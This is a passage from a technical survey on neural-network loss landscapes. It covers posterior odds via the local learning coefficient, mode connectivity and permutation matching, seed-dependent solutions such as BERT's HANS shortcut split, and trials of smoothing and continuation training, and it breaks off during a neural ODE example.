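Bayesian statistics gives another rule for choosing between minima, one that accounts for the space around them. It assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters after seeing $n$ examples, rather than following a single training run. This posterior is proportional to a prior density times $e^{-nL(\theta)}$, where $L$ is the average loss per example. A region with slightly higher loss can have a higher total probability if it contains many more low-loss settings.

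Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures this with the local learning coefficient $\lambda$. The coefficient describes the region around a minimum where the loss is less than $\epsilon$ above its minimum value. For small $\epsilon$, halving $\epsilon$ divides the volume of this region by about $2^\lambda$. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with $d$ parameters has $\lambda = d/2$. The two-weight model of the photographs has a line of minima, so the region is a strip, and only its width shrinks, in proportion to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Its coefficient is therefore 1/2 instead of 1. A lower coefficient means that more changes to the parameters leave the loss almost the same.

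For regions around two minima A and B, Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give the logarithm of the posterior odds as

$$\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \approx n\,(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n$$

Suppose A's loss is lower by 0.001 and its coefficient is higher by 2. The log odds of A over B are then $0.001n - 2\log n$. At $n = 10{,}000$ this is about −8.4, so the posterior odds are about 4,500 to 1 for B. At $n = 100{,}000$ it is about 77, so A is overwhelmingly more probable. The two are equally probable near $n = 19{,}800$. The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than $\log n$, including a constant that depends partly on the prior, and these can move the crossover point. For instance, if they added 3 to the log odds, the crossover would be at about $n = 16{,}400$.

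When the losses are equal, only the coefficients matter, and more data strengthens the preference. A difference of 2 between the coefficients gives odds of $n^2$ to 1, or 100 million to 1 at $n = 10{,}000$. The coefficients also depend on the data, so Wang and Murfet use the coefficients to choose which training examples to reweight. That method belongs with the later experiments.

The coefficient $\lambda$ can stay constant while curvature changes. It equals $1/2$ at every point on the curve $uv = 1$, although the trace of the Hessian ranges from 2 to infinity. The $\log n$ term is therefore the same at all of these points, even though label noise distinguishes between them.

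These results describe the posterior, and SGD is not a procedure for sampling from it. Wang and Murfet describe SGD's agreement with the posterior as a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support, not a theorem. Randomly sampling solutions is one way to test it. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) likewise describe applying this Bayesian theory to networks trained by stochastic optimisation as a proposed extension. In practice, researchers treat the neighbourhood of a trained network as its own small Bayesian model and estimate the coefficient there.

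The agreement fails for the diagonal network. Its exact fits for $2a + b = 2$ all have a coefficient of 1/2, so the formula gives no reason to prefer (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.4). The posterior for a fixed prior also doesn't depend on where a training run begins, but gradient flow ends at (0.800, 0.400) from $\alpha = 10$ and at (0.995, 0.010) from $\alpha = 0.01$.

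## Measurements of loss landscapes and repeated runs

A formula predicts which exact fit a run of the diagonal network will reach. Ordinary networks have no such formula, so researchers train many of them and compare the results to measure how separate the solutions are, how early a run settles on one, and how often networks with the same score behave differently.

### Paths between trained networks

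The simplest comparison follows the straight line between two trained networks in parameter space and measures the loss along it. The barrier is the largest rise above what the two ends would lead one to expect:

$$B = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\bigl[L(\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B) - \alpha L(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\bigr]$$

A barrier can separate two sets of weights that compute the same function. For example, suppose a ReLU network has two hidden units and no biases. The input and output weights are both 1 for the first unit and both −1 for the second, so the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$. Exchanging the units gives the same function, but halfway along the line between the two sets of weights, all four weights are zero, and so is the output. If the target is $x$ and the loss is half the squared error, averaged over the inputs 1 and −1,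 the barrier is 0.5.

A bent path lowers the barrier to 0.25 but no further. The first unit's input weight has to pass through zero on its way from 1 to −1, and at that moment the other unit can fit only one of the two inputs. A third hidden unit with an output weight of zero removes the barrier completely:

1. Set the spare unit's input weight to 1, which has no effect on the output.
2. Gradually transfer the first unit's output weight to the spare unit.
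3. Change the first unit's input weight to −1, now that the unit is idle, and transfer the second unit's output weight to it.
4. Change the second unit's input weight to 1 and transfer the spare unit's output weight to it.

The two units have changed places, and the output was $x$ the whole time.

In *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, Freeman and Bruna (2016) give a similar example in which every path between two good ReLU networks crosses a region of high loss. They also prove that for networks with one hidden layer, the unavoidable rise in loss shrinks as the layer gets wider, at a rate that depends on how smooth the data distribution is. In experiments on image and text networks, they found low-loss paths at every stage of training, but the paths became much more curved as the loss fell.

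For a large network, finding such a path requires a search. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018) uses the nudged elastic band, a method from chemistry. The method places a chain of intermediate networks between two trained ones, which stay fixed. Each intermediate network moves downhill on the loss, but only at right angles to the chain. Imaginary springs along the chain keep the networks from bunching up at the ends. The highest loss on the finished chain is an upper limit on the barrier, since a path with a lower maximum loss may exist.

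These searches established mode connectivity for standard image classifiers, meaning that a curved path of nearly constant loss joins networks trained from different random starts, even where the straight line between them has a high barrier. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018) reported this in the same year. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, then found that whole multi-dimensional regions of low loss, not just single paths, join many independently trained networks.

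Very small networks can have quite different loss landscapes. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) applied the elastic band to a network with 136 weights. Along the path from a local minimum to a global one, the loss was flat and slightly bumpy until it dropped sharply near the global minimum. This fits the old worry about bad minima more than the later findings on large networks.

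Networks connected by a path of low loss can still behave differently. In the two-weight model of the photographs, a straight line of zero loss joins the network that uses only the animal to the one that uses only the background. Mode connectivity does suggest that in large networks a ridge is often not what keeps a run from reaching the wanted solution. A path of low loss may exist, but nothing makes gradient descent follow it.

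### Matching hidden units

The barrier of 0.5 in the example disappears if one reorders the hidden units of one network before drawing the line. Permutation matching applies this idea to networks trained separately. It looks for the order of one network's units that brings its weights, or its units' activity on the same inputs, as close as possible to the other network's. There are too many orders to try them all, so practical algorithms look for a good order that may not be the best.

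Entezari and co-authors, and then Ainsworth and co-authors, found that renumbering hidden units could remove much or all of the loss barrier between some image classifiers trained from different starts. In those cases, much of the apparent variety among the trained networks came from the arbitrary numbering of their hidden units.

Matching by reordering units can leave a barrier between equivalent networks, because ReLU units can also be rescaled. For example, input and output weights of (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) are equivalent, but halfway between them the weights are (2.5, 0.625), whose product is 1.56 instead of 1. For a single training example with input 1 and label 1, this creates a barrier of about 0.16 in half the squared error, which no reordering can remove. A barrier that remains after matching may also mean that the algorithm missed a better order, or that the networks really differ.

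Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) encountered this ambiguity in *The Butterfly Effect* when they compared pairs of networks that had started out almost identical. Matching did not lower the barriers between the networks in each pair. They argue that the paired networks had learned different functions, because the same algorithm does lower barriers between networks from unrelated starts. They do not rule out that a better algorithm would succeed. They also found that pairs with larger barriers had less similar internal activity. This is weaker evidence that the functions differed, because Theiss and colleagues showed that networks with nearly uncorrelated activity can compute exactly the same function.

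### When a run commits to a region

If chance can change which region a run ends in at the start of training but not at the end, there should be a point in between after which it no longer can. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, located this point with a branching experiment. They trained a network for $k$ steps, made two copies, and trained each copy to the end with its own random data order and random image alterations. They then measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the finished networks. They called the network stable at step $k$ if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along this line, averaged over nine combinations of starts and runs.

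When they copied the network at step 0, only the smallest one was stable. For all the others, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing, even though both copies had begun with exactly the same weights. The copies became stable fairly early:

| Network | Images | Copies stay connected from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | the start | 0% |
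| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (large photo collection) | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The figures for the two ImageNet networks were measured on test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 was not stable at any of the points tried.

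Copies that branch off later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues tested this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by giving every copy a full-length training run with the learning rate reset to its initial schedule. The results did not change, so the pattern depended on the state of the network at the branching point rather than on the remaining training time.

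The experiment was useful in pruning, which removes most of a network's weights. The sparsest pruned networks trained to full accuracy only if they were stable in this sense. *Model Merging* (2026) still uses the test to explain when one can average the weights of two networks without losing accuracy.

A run can be committed to a linearly connected region without being committed to one behaviour. For example, a branching experiment would count the animal-only and background-only networks of the photograph model as the same outcome. The table therefore shows only when the data order stops moving a run between regions. After that, an intervention might still move the run within its region, and an intervention stronger than ordinary noise might push it out.

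### A change to one weight

Frankle and colleagues gave each copy of the network different noise for the rest of training. Kwok and colleagues instead removed all randomness, so two identical copies would end up identical, then made a single change to one copy. Any difference at the end must come from that change.

In experiments with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a change at the start of training with 0.01 percent of the scale of the initial weights reliably produced a large barrier between the finished networks. Changing only one weight was enough. The same changes had much less effect after 0.5 percent of training, while the learning rate was still warming up. Halfway through training, only changes of about 10 percent of the initial scale still produced a barrier.

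A longer warm-up, larger batches, and a wider network with fewer layers made the outcome less sensitive. The Adam optimiser and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) made it more sensitive. The wide network combined with the long warm-up still produced barriers when the change came at the very start.

The experiment reproduces Kolen and Pollack's 1990 finding at a much larger scale and also shows when the sensitivity fades. A very small push can change which region training ends in if it comes early enough, much like a weak push near a pitchfork bifurcation. But the experiment gives no way to predict which region a given push leads to, and rounding differences in the hardware may be enough to undo the choice.

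Networks that start from pretrained weights are usually much less sensitive, though more pretraining does not always help. Kwok and colleagues took versions of BERT, a 2018 Google language model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on five specific tasks. On two of these tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining gave the largest barriers. Longer pretraining could also make fine-tuning on mathematics problems less stable in OLMo, a more recent language model.

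### Equal scores and different rules

Barriers describe parameters, but experimenters usually care about behaviour. The best-known study of behaviour across repeated runs is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI. Each MNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second. Every run began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small added classifier and the order of the examples.

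The 100 networks performed very similarly on the usual test, new MNLI pairs, where they all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. Any two of them agreed on 93.1 percent of the answers on average. Of the 9,815 pairs, all 100 networks got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut, lexical overlap, is to answer that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all of its words appear in the first. This fails for "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". Across the runs, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent on pairs where the overlap shortcut fails, and from 0 to 66 percent on those that simply swap subject and object. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the lowest-scoring networks were applying the shortcut consistently.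 Accuracy on the other five main categories of HANS varied much less.

McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many local minima that attract training equally. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues tested a version of this on the same trained networks in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022). They took the five networks that did best on the overlap pairs and the five that did worst, and measured the MNLI loss along straight lines between their weights. Lines between networks in the same group had little or no barrier, while lines between the groups often had a large one.

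They then sorted all the networks into clusters by the barriers between them, using only the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs. On HANS, networks in the larger cluster responded to sentence structure and made mistakes that depend on it, while those in the smaller cluster treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words. Cluster membership predicted the overlap score much better than the sharpness of the minimum did, which is further evidence against choosing solutions by flatness alone. A second task, detecting paraphrased questions, gave a similar split.

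The clusters also became more distinct as training continued. On the paraphrase task, networks near the boundary of the shortcut cluster sometimes drifted into the other one, while those near the centre of either cluster moved further in. Longer training would therefore not have moved most of the shortcut networks out of their cluster. However, an experimenter could measure the barriers early in training to decide which runs to stop.

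The clusters also differ slightly in ordinary MNLI accuracy, and neither study matched the networks on training loss, so part of the difference between clusters could come from how well each run fitted the data. The results contradicted earlier work on images, in which networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights had ended in one connected region.

### Outcomes that fall into clusters

BERT is now an old and small model, but later studies have found the same kind of split in other settings and with better controls. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The other also requires proper nesting, so it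 rejects ")(".

All 270 networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on ordinary strings. On strings where the two rules give different answers, most networks followed one rule or the other fairly consistently. A small third cluster relied only on the first symbol for these strings, a shortcut they did not use on ordinary strings.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, looked at the distribution over many more seeds per setting. In one experiment, they trained small language models to turn statements into questions. For "the dog that has barked can run", the English rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front and gives "can the dog that has barked run?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "has the dog that barked can run?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules.

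Six-layer models were trained with 80 different random seeds. Most runs followed the English rule on nearly all test sentences, some followed the simple rule on nearly all, and few fell in between, so the distribution was bimodal (it had two peaks). Three-layer models clustered around 70 percent and followed neither rule consistently. The share of runs in each peak depended on the other sentences in the training data. When 10 percent of those sentences had the nested grammar that favours the English rule, the runs split between the two rules. Even at 100 percent, some runs followed the simple rule.

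The split also appeared in a larger pretrained model. Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters to random weights, then retrained the model 80 times on news text mixed with 10 percent multiple-choice questions. Some runs ended near zero accuracy on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, because they did not answer in the right format. Others scored at least 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. The distribution of training loss across seeds had only one peak, but the questions were part of the training data, so the failed runs may have fitted that part less well. The question-formation experiment is cleaner evidence that runs can reach different solutions that fit the training data equally well. With 1.5 billion parameters and the same mixture, all runs learned the format, so a split at one size may disappear at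 a larger one.

Other work found that the results of repeated runs vary near the limit of what a network can learn. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) trained generative models on data that obey a parity rule, which depends on whether a group of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. With groups of four bits, all runs learned the rule at nearly the same time. With groups of six and 4,096 training examples, two of three runs of a diffusion model learned it, and the third memorised examples instead. Three runs are too few to estimate the odds well, since two successes in three are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent.

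Many properties hardly vary between seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds of language models across 3,264 combinations of grammatical test and training configuration. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, or about one percentage point of accuracy for a model well above chance. But the score compresses differences near and below chance, so the whole range that McCoy and colleagues found on the overlap pairs, from 5 to 55 percent, would be a gap of only 0.13. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped the internal organisation of four small language models and found that its large-scale structure was very similar across seeds, though models with such similar structure could still follow different rules on unusual inputs.

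A bimodal distribution shows that the same training procedure can reach both solutions, and it provides a baseline for testing whether an intervention can steer training. If half of 80 ordinary runs follow the wanted rule and 70 percent of 80 treated runs do, the gap is about 2.6 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. Ordinary runs alone can't show that any intervention selects the rule, because only the seed differs between them. Reusing a seed that led to the wanted rule reproduces one run, but there is no reason to expect that seed to work again once the data or the architecture changes.

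Li and colleagues also varied depth and weight decay, which is closer to an intervention. All the one-layer networks trained with weight decay followed the counting rule, while some trained without it used the first-symbol shortcut. Weight decay also shifted three-layer networks towards counting, but shifted two-layer networks towards nesting. An experimenter who tried only one depth would therefore have drawn the wrong general conclusion about which rule weight decay favours.

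The networks' internal activity on ordinary strings helped predict which rule they would follow on the others. Networks with attention heads that tracked nesting usually followed the nesting rule. (An attention head is a component that determines which parts of the input to combine.) But when Li and colleagues disabled these heads, they found that some had made the network less likely to follow the rule they predicted. An internal feature like this can help sort trained networks, but strengthening it during training might not produce the rule.

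### Volume and algorithm

How often a solution appears could depend on how much of parameter space it occupies or on how the optimiser moves. Random sampling separates these explanations because it uses no optimiser. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang and co-authors repeatedly drew random parameters until a network classified every training example correctly. This is feasible only for very small training sets, where the resulting networks had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD.

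*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard et al., 2021) compared how often SGD reached a given function with the estimated probability that random parameters fitting the training data would express it. The two correlated strongly. So gradient descent may not be needed to explain why typical solutions generalise, at least on small problems. The solutions that occupy the most volume are also a reasonable first guess at where an ordinary run will end. These results support the Bayesian account behind the local learning coefficient, though the sampling experiments measure total volume, not that coefficient.

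Two methods can agree on average and still differ in individual runs. In the photograph model, suppose we draw both weights uniformly between −1 and 1 and keep only the pairs that nearly fit. The kept values of $w_1$ spread evenly from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. Gradient descent from (0, 0) gives exactly 0.5 every time. Both methods therefore give the same average prediction for an animal on an unfamiliar background, even though sampling can return almost any network on the line. Liu and colleagues' adversarial initialisation also shows that training can reach a solution that random sampling would almost never find.

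The choice of optimiser also changes which part of the landscape training reaches. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) compared SGD with a quasi-Newton method, which estimates curvature from recent gradients and uses it to choose each step. They trained four small networks on handwritten digits, each from 75 random starts per optimiser, and kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss. They also saved the network from each of these runs when its test loss was lowest.

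Each path between two solutions was a straight line plus a sum of ten sine waves, with the size of each wave adjusted to lower the loss along the path. The height of a path is the highest loss on it. The comparison used 300 random pairs from each set of solutions. In three of the four networks, paths between SGD solutions were lower than paths between quasi-Newton solutions, both for the fully trained networks and for those saved at their lowest test loss. The exception was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The quasi-Newton solutions were also farther apart than the SGD solutions.

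However, the quasi-Newton method reached a considerably lower training loss than SGD, while the best test losses were similar. Since its fully trained solutions started lower and their paths still rose higher, the difference in barriers is real for the paths that the search found, but some of it might disappear at equal training loss. The quasi-Newton runs also used the whole training set at every step, while the SGD runs used batches of 64 images, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of curvature information from the effect of noise.

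## Trials of continuation and smoothing on neural networks

Smoothing may work on neural networks even though their losses rarely meet the conditions of the smoothing theorems. Several groups have trained networks by continuation and compared them with networks trained in the ordinary way. Almost all of these groups measured loss or accuracy, so their results mainly show how well the methods optimise.

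### Smoothing a small digit classifier

Hazan and colleagues tried graduated optimisation on a network with one hidden layer of 30 ReLU units. They trained it with a squared-error loss to classify MNIST digits reduced from 28 by 28 pixels to 10 by 10. The smoothing radius started at 7 and halved at each stage.

In the first stage, the perturbation of radius 7 is spread over all 3,340 parameters of the network, which has 100 inputs, 30 hidden units and 10 outputs. A typical perturbation therefore moves each parameter by only about $7/\sqrt{3340} \approx 0.12$. This is close to the usual starting size of the weights, since a common rule for ReLU layers with 100 inputs draws them with a standard deviation of 0.14.

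The baseline was plain SGD with batches of 100 images and a learning rate of $0.01\,(1 + 10^{-4}t)^{-3/4}$ at step $t$, the best rule from a grid search. It often stalled at a relatively high loss. Training then continued from the weights of such a run after 50,000 steps, with a fixed radius of 1, 3, 5 or 7. The larger radii reduced the error faster at first, in sudden drops, but the smaller radii eventually reached a much better solution. The smoothing theorems predict this trade-off.

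The full schedule, from 7 downwards, then lowered the loss faster than plain SGD and ended at a lower value. Hazan and colleagues show this in learning curves but don't report the number of runs or the test accuracy. By step 50,000, the baseline's rule had cut the learning rate to 26 percent of its starting value, so part of the stall may come from small steps rather than from a narrow valley.

### Smoothing a residual network

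Sato and Iiduka tried explicit smoothing on a much larger network, a ResNet18 with about 11.2 million parameters. They trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They smoothed with Gaussian noise and reduced the noise after each of 200 epochs. They tried initial noise levels of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, with three runs each, and compared them with SGD without added noise.

No noise level gave a clearly lower training loss than plain SGD. The loss matched SGD's only when the noise was nearly zero, and more noise interfered with training. Sato and Iiduka therefore saw no benefit in applying explicit smoothing to deep networks.

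They say the cause is theoretically unknown but suggest the number of parameters. They give 23,860 parameters for Hazan and colleagues' network, which would be correct for 28 by 28 pixel images. Hazan and colleagues used 10 by 10 images, so their network has 3,340. The ResNet18 is therefore about 3,350 times as large, rather than 470 times, which widens the gap they point to.

Dimension could plausibly matter. Smoothing penalises the trace of the Hessian, which sums the curvature over all parameters, so the same noise per weight can distort the loss of a larger network much more. But the two trials also differ in several other ways:

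- The noise levels may not be comparable. The description of the ResNet18 experiment does not give the variance of the Gaussian noise. If 0.1 is the standard deviation for each weight, the whole perturbation has a length of about 335. If the noise has a typical length of 1 before scaling, the length is only 0.1.
- The schedules spend their time differently. Hazan and colleagues' algorithm uses the weakest smoothing for roughly three quarters of its steps. Sato and Iiduka's schedule keeps at least half of the initial noise until halfway through training.
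- ResNet18 normalises the activity of its layers, so doubling a layer's weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the relative size of the noise. Training can therefore weaken the smoothing by growing the weights.

Another explanation is that smoothing had little to improve on the ResNet18. Plain SGD usually fits the training images well with that network, as it did for Liu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, whereas the small digit classifier stalled at a high loss. A method for escaping bad minima can't help much if the run never reaches one. This explanation seems at least as plausible as the dimension hypothesis. Training one architecture at several widths, with the noise per weight held fixed, would help to separate the two explanations.

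Explicit smoothing did better on standard test functions. Sato and Iiduka ran it on 16 of them, each with 50 variables, from 50 random starts. On several, it clearly beat a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation, two established global search methods. But they set a separate step-size rule for each function and took the competitors' results from another paper. Many of the functions also resemble Rastrigin's, which suits smoothing well.

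### Schedules for the learning rate and batch size

Sato and Iiduka got better results from the noise already in SGD. According to their formula, this noise smooths the loss less as the learning rate falls or the batch size grows.

ResNet18 reached a lower training loss and a higher test accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a falling learning rate, a growing batch size, or both than with a constant learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128. The two schedules with growing batches did best. With momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, the schedules again beat constant settings, both on ResNet18 and on a wider residual network. A ResNet34 trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs reached its lowest training loss when the learning rate fell linearly or stayed high for longer before falling.

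These results are useful, but a good schedule would lower the loss even if there were no bad minima to avoid. For example, suppose SGD minimizes a single bowl, $f(x) = hx^2/2$, using gradients whose noise has variance $v$. With a small constant learning rate $\eta$, its loss stays above the minimum by about $\eta v/4$ on average, so cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.025 cuts this excess to about a quarter. Outperforming constant settings is therefore weak evidence that a schedule helps SGD escape bad minima.

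In their paper on SGD's noise, Sato and Iiduka describe an experiment that comes closer to testing the theory. They changed the settings every 40 epochs so that the nominal smoothing always fell by the same factor, $1/\sqrt{2}$. For ResNet18 the schedules were as follows, with the number of updates calculated from CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images:

| Schedule | Learning rate | Batch size | Updates in 200 epochs |
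|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 128 | about 78,000 |
| Falling rate | 0.1 to 0.025 | 128 | about 78,000 |
| Growing batch | 0.1 | 16 to 256 | about 242,000 |
| Both | 0.1 to 0.056 | 32 to 162 | about 163,000 |

Sato and Iiduka argue that the three changing schedules should in theory optimise exactly the same sequence of smoothed functions, and they attribute the runs' different final losses to the different learning rates. But by their own formula, the schedules also differed in smoothing, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the square root of the batch size. At the start, this ratio was 0.0088 when only the learning rate fell, 0.025 when only the batch grew and 0.018 when both changed. The growing-batch runs therefore had 2.8 times the nominal smoothing of the falling-rate runs at every stage, and they also made about three times as many updates.

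On ImageNet, two of the schedules had the same nominal smoothing throughout. Their results still differed, but one made about a third more updates than the other. Sato and Iiduka add that none of these runs was a full graduated optimisation, because the noise never fell to zero.

The same paper has some evidence that noise affects the kind of minimum a run reaches. Across 156 ResNet18 runs with constant settings, those with stronger nominal smoothing tended to reach flatter solutions. Test accuracy was highest at intermediate smoothing and had no clear relation to sharpness. But batch sizes ranged from 2 to 8,192, so 200 epochs gave fewer than 1,500 updates with the largest batch and 5 million with the smallest. Some of the sharp solutions may therefore be undertrained. The smoothing scale is also uncertain, because its formula treats the gradient variance as a constant, but the estimated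 variance fell from 12,800 to 256 as the learning rate rose.

A stronger test would give every run the same long, low-noise final phase and vary only the noise before it. If runs with noisier early training still ended at a lower loss, the early smoothing would be the cause.

### Networks that start out linear

Another way to build an easy problem is to simplify the network itself. In *Mollifying Networks*, Gulcehre, Moczulski and colleagues (2016) start with layers that copy their input, so the whole network is a linear model with a convex loss. The layers then gradually become nonlinear during training.

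During training, each hidden unit chooses at random between copying and computing:

$$h_i^{l} = \pi_i\,h_i^{l-1} + (1-\pi_i)\,\tilde h_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the output of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and $\pi_i$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. $\tilde h_i^{l}$ is the unit's usual nonlinear output, with noise that pushes it towards a linear approximation, and $p$ also controls the strength of this noise. At $p = 1$ the layer only copies its input, and at $p = 0$ it is an ordinary layer.

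The schedule depends on how well training is going. At step $t$, layer $l$ of $L$ uses

$$p = 1 - e^{-k v_t l/(tL)}$$

where $v_t$ is a running average of the loss and $k$ is a constant. For example, if $k v_t$ stays at 1,000 in a ten-layer network, the top layer copies with probability 0.63 at step 1,000 and 0.10 at step 10,000. The bottom layer is already down to 0.10 at step 1,000. A high loss keeps the network simple for longer.

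Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, need a different easy problem. For the LSTM, a standard recurrent network, Gulcehre and colleagues start with the gates fixed so that the $t$-th item gets weight $1/t$ and the old memory gets weight $1 - 1/t$. The memory is then a plain average of the inputs, so it does not depend on their order until training releases the gates.

| Task | Network | Ordinary training | Mollified training |
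|---|---|---|---|
| Pentomino | 6 layers, sigmoid units | 69.5% accuracy | 75.15% accuracy |
| CIFAR-10 | 110 layers, residual | 91.78% accuracy | 92.45% accuracy |
| Penn Treebank | 2-layer LSTM | perplexity 128.4 | perplexity 123.6 |

Pentomino is a toy task in which the network must tell whether one of three shapes in an image differs from the others. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the next word, and the improvement here corresponds to a drop in loss of about 0.04 per word. In a fourth trial, a six-layer network learned 40-bit parity faster than a comparison network with residual connections and batch normalisation.

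The largest gain came on the task designed to be hard to optimise, where a continuation method should help. The CIFAR-10 result is weaker. The gap is 67 of 10,000 test images, less than twice the standard error from the size of the test set alone, and Gulcehre and colleagues report no spread across runs. A third method, stochastic depth, reached 93.25 percent by skipping layers at random during training, without moving gradually from a linear network to a nonlinear one. Some of the mollified network's advantage on this task could therefore come from the regularising effect of random skipping rather than from continuation. The same doubt applies to the LSTM result, because that baseline had no regularisation either.

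### Activation homotopies

Pathak and Paffenroth change the activation function without noise, using the same mixture of linear and nonlinear outputs that Alexander studied. A second homotopy changes the brightness of the images and leaves the network unchanged.

They followed the path both by natural continuation and by pseudo-arclength steps. For each arclength step, they predicted the next solution by drawing a line through the last two, then trained the weights and the homotopy parameter $\lambda$ together, with a penalty for moving away from the plane perpendicular to that line. They retrained with the Adam optimiser in both methods, and the baseline was Adam from a random start.

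The data were MNIST digits reduced to 6 by 6 pixels. These are the results for a one-layer classifier:

| Training | Homotopy | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | none | 0.64 | 78.0% |
| Natural continuation | activation | 0.58 | 81.4% |
| Natural continuation | brightness | 0.51 | 82.7% |
| Pseudo-arclength | activation | 0.51 | 83.4% |
| Pseudo-arclength | brightness | 0.759 | 77.2% |

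The differences in accuracy follow the differences in training loss, so they seem to come from better or worse optimisation. The table has no error bars, and Pathak and Paffenroth do not report training the baseline for as many steps as the whole sequence of continuation problems. A baseline that had not finished training would produce the same pattern.

There is little evidence that the arclength steps themselves help. They helped with the activation homotopy but made the brightness homotopy perform worse than plain Adam. On a three-layer autoencoder with sigmoid units, natural continuation lowered the test loss from 0.0458 to 0.0401, and arclength steps lowered it only slightly further, to 0.0399. Arclength steps are meant to get past folds, so the case for them also needs evidence that the paths had folds, which final losses can't provide.

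### Adding layers gradually

Chen and Hao begin with a smaller network and blend in a larger one:

$$H(x; t) = (1-t)\,y_i(x) + t\,y_{i+1}(x)$$

where $y_i$ is the output of the network with $i$ layers and $t$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. The same formula can widen a layer. In one example, the network approximates the sine of a sum of inputs, and its hidden layer grows from 10 units to 20.

Their illustration of the method has a symmetry problem. It adds a second layer with three units and copies the old network's output into the first unit, so the function does not change at $t = 0$. All the weights into and out of the other two units start at zero. These two units receive identical gradients at every step, even with random batches, so they stay identical and together add no more than one unit's worth of flexibility. A practical version has to give their weights different starting values,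 which can influence which solution training reaches.

Chen and Hao report that on CIFAR-10, their method reduced the test error of VGG13, an image network with 13 layers, by 11.86 percent compared with ordinary training. This is presumably a relative reduction, so an error rate of 7 percent would fall to about 6.2 percent. They used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs for both methods, ran each method from 15 random starts, and reported only the best run.

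Reporting only the best run can hide how often a method reaches a good minimum, which is what matters for control. If ordinary training reaches a good minimum in one run out of five, at least one of 15 runs will reach it about 96 percent of the time. Judged by its best run, a method that always reached the good minimum would therefore look hardly better. The share of good runs would distinguish the two methods, and 15 runs are enough to estimate it roughly.

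### Differential equations

Continuation has a clearer advantage in fitting differential equations, where bad minima are a practical problem. In a neural differential equation, a network outputs a rate of change, and a solver follows that rate forward in time from an initial state to predict a trajectory. The loss compares this trajectory with data. A small error in the rate can accumulate into a large error in the trajectory.

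One parameter is enough to show how this creates bad minima. Suppose the data come from a point that moves around a circle of radius 1 at an angular speed of 2, and the model has to learn that speed. Both start at the same position. If the model's speed is wrong by $\Delta$, the squared distance between the two points, averaged over a duration $T$, is

$$L(\Delta) = 2 - \frac{2\sin(\Delta T)}{\Delta T}$$

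For $T = 20$, gradient descent with small steps finds the correct speed only if it starts within about 0.22 of that speed. A run that starts at a speed of 1.5 gets stuck near 1.61, with a loss of 1.74. Doubling the duration halves the range of starting speeds that work, so more data from the same motion makes training harder.

Ko and co-authors (2023), in *Homotopy-based Training of NeuralODEs for Accurate Dynamics Discovery*, remove such minima by adding a pull towards the data. The model's rate of change gains the term $-K(\text{state} - \text{data})$, and training gradually reduces $K$ to zero. In the circle example, once the effect of the start has died out, the squared distance becomes

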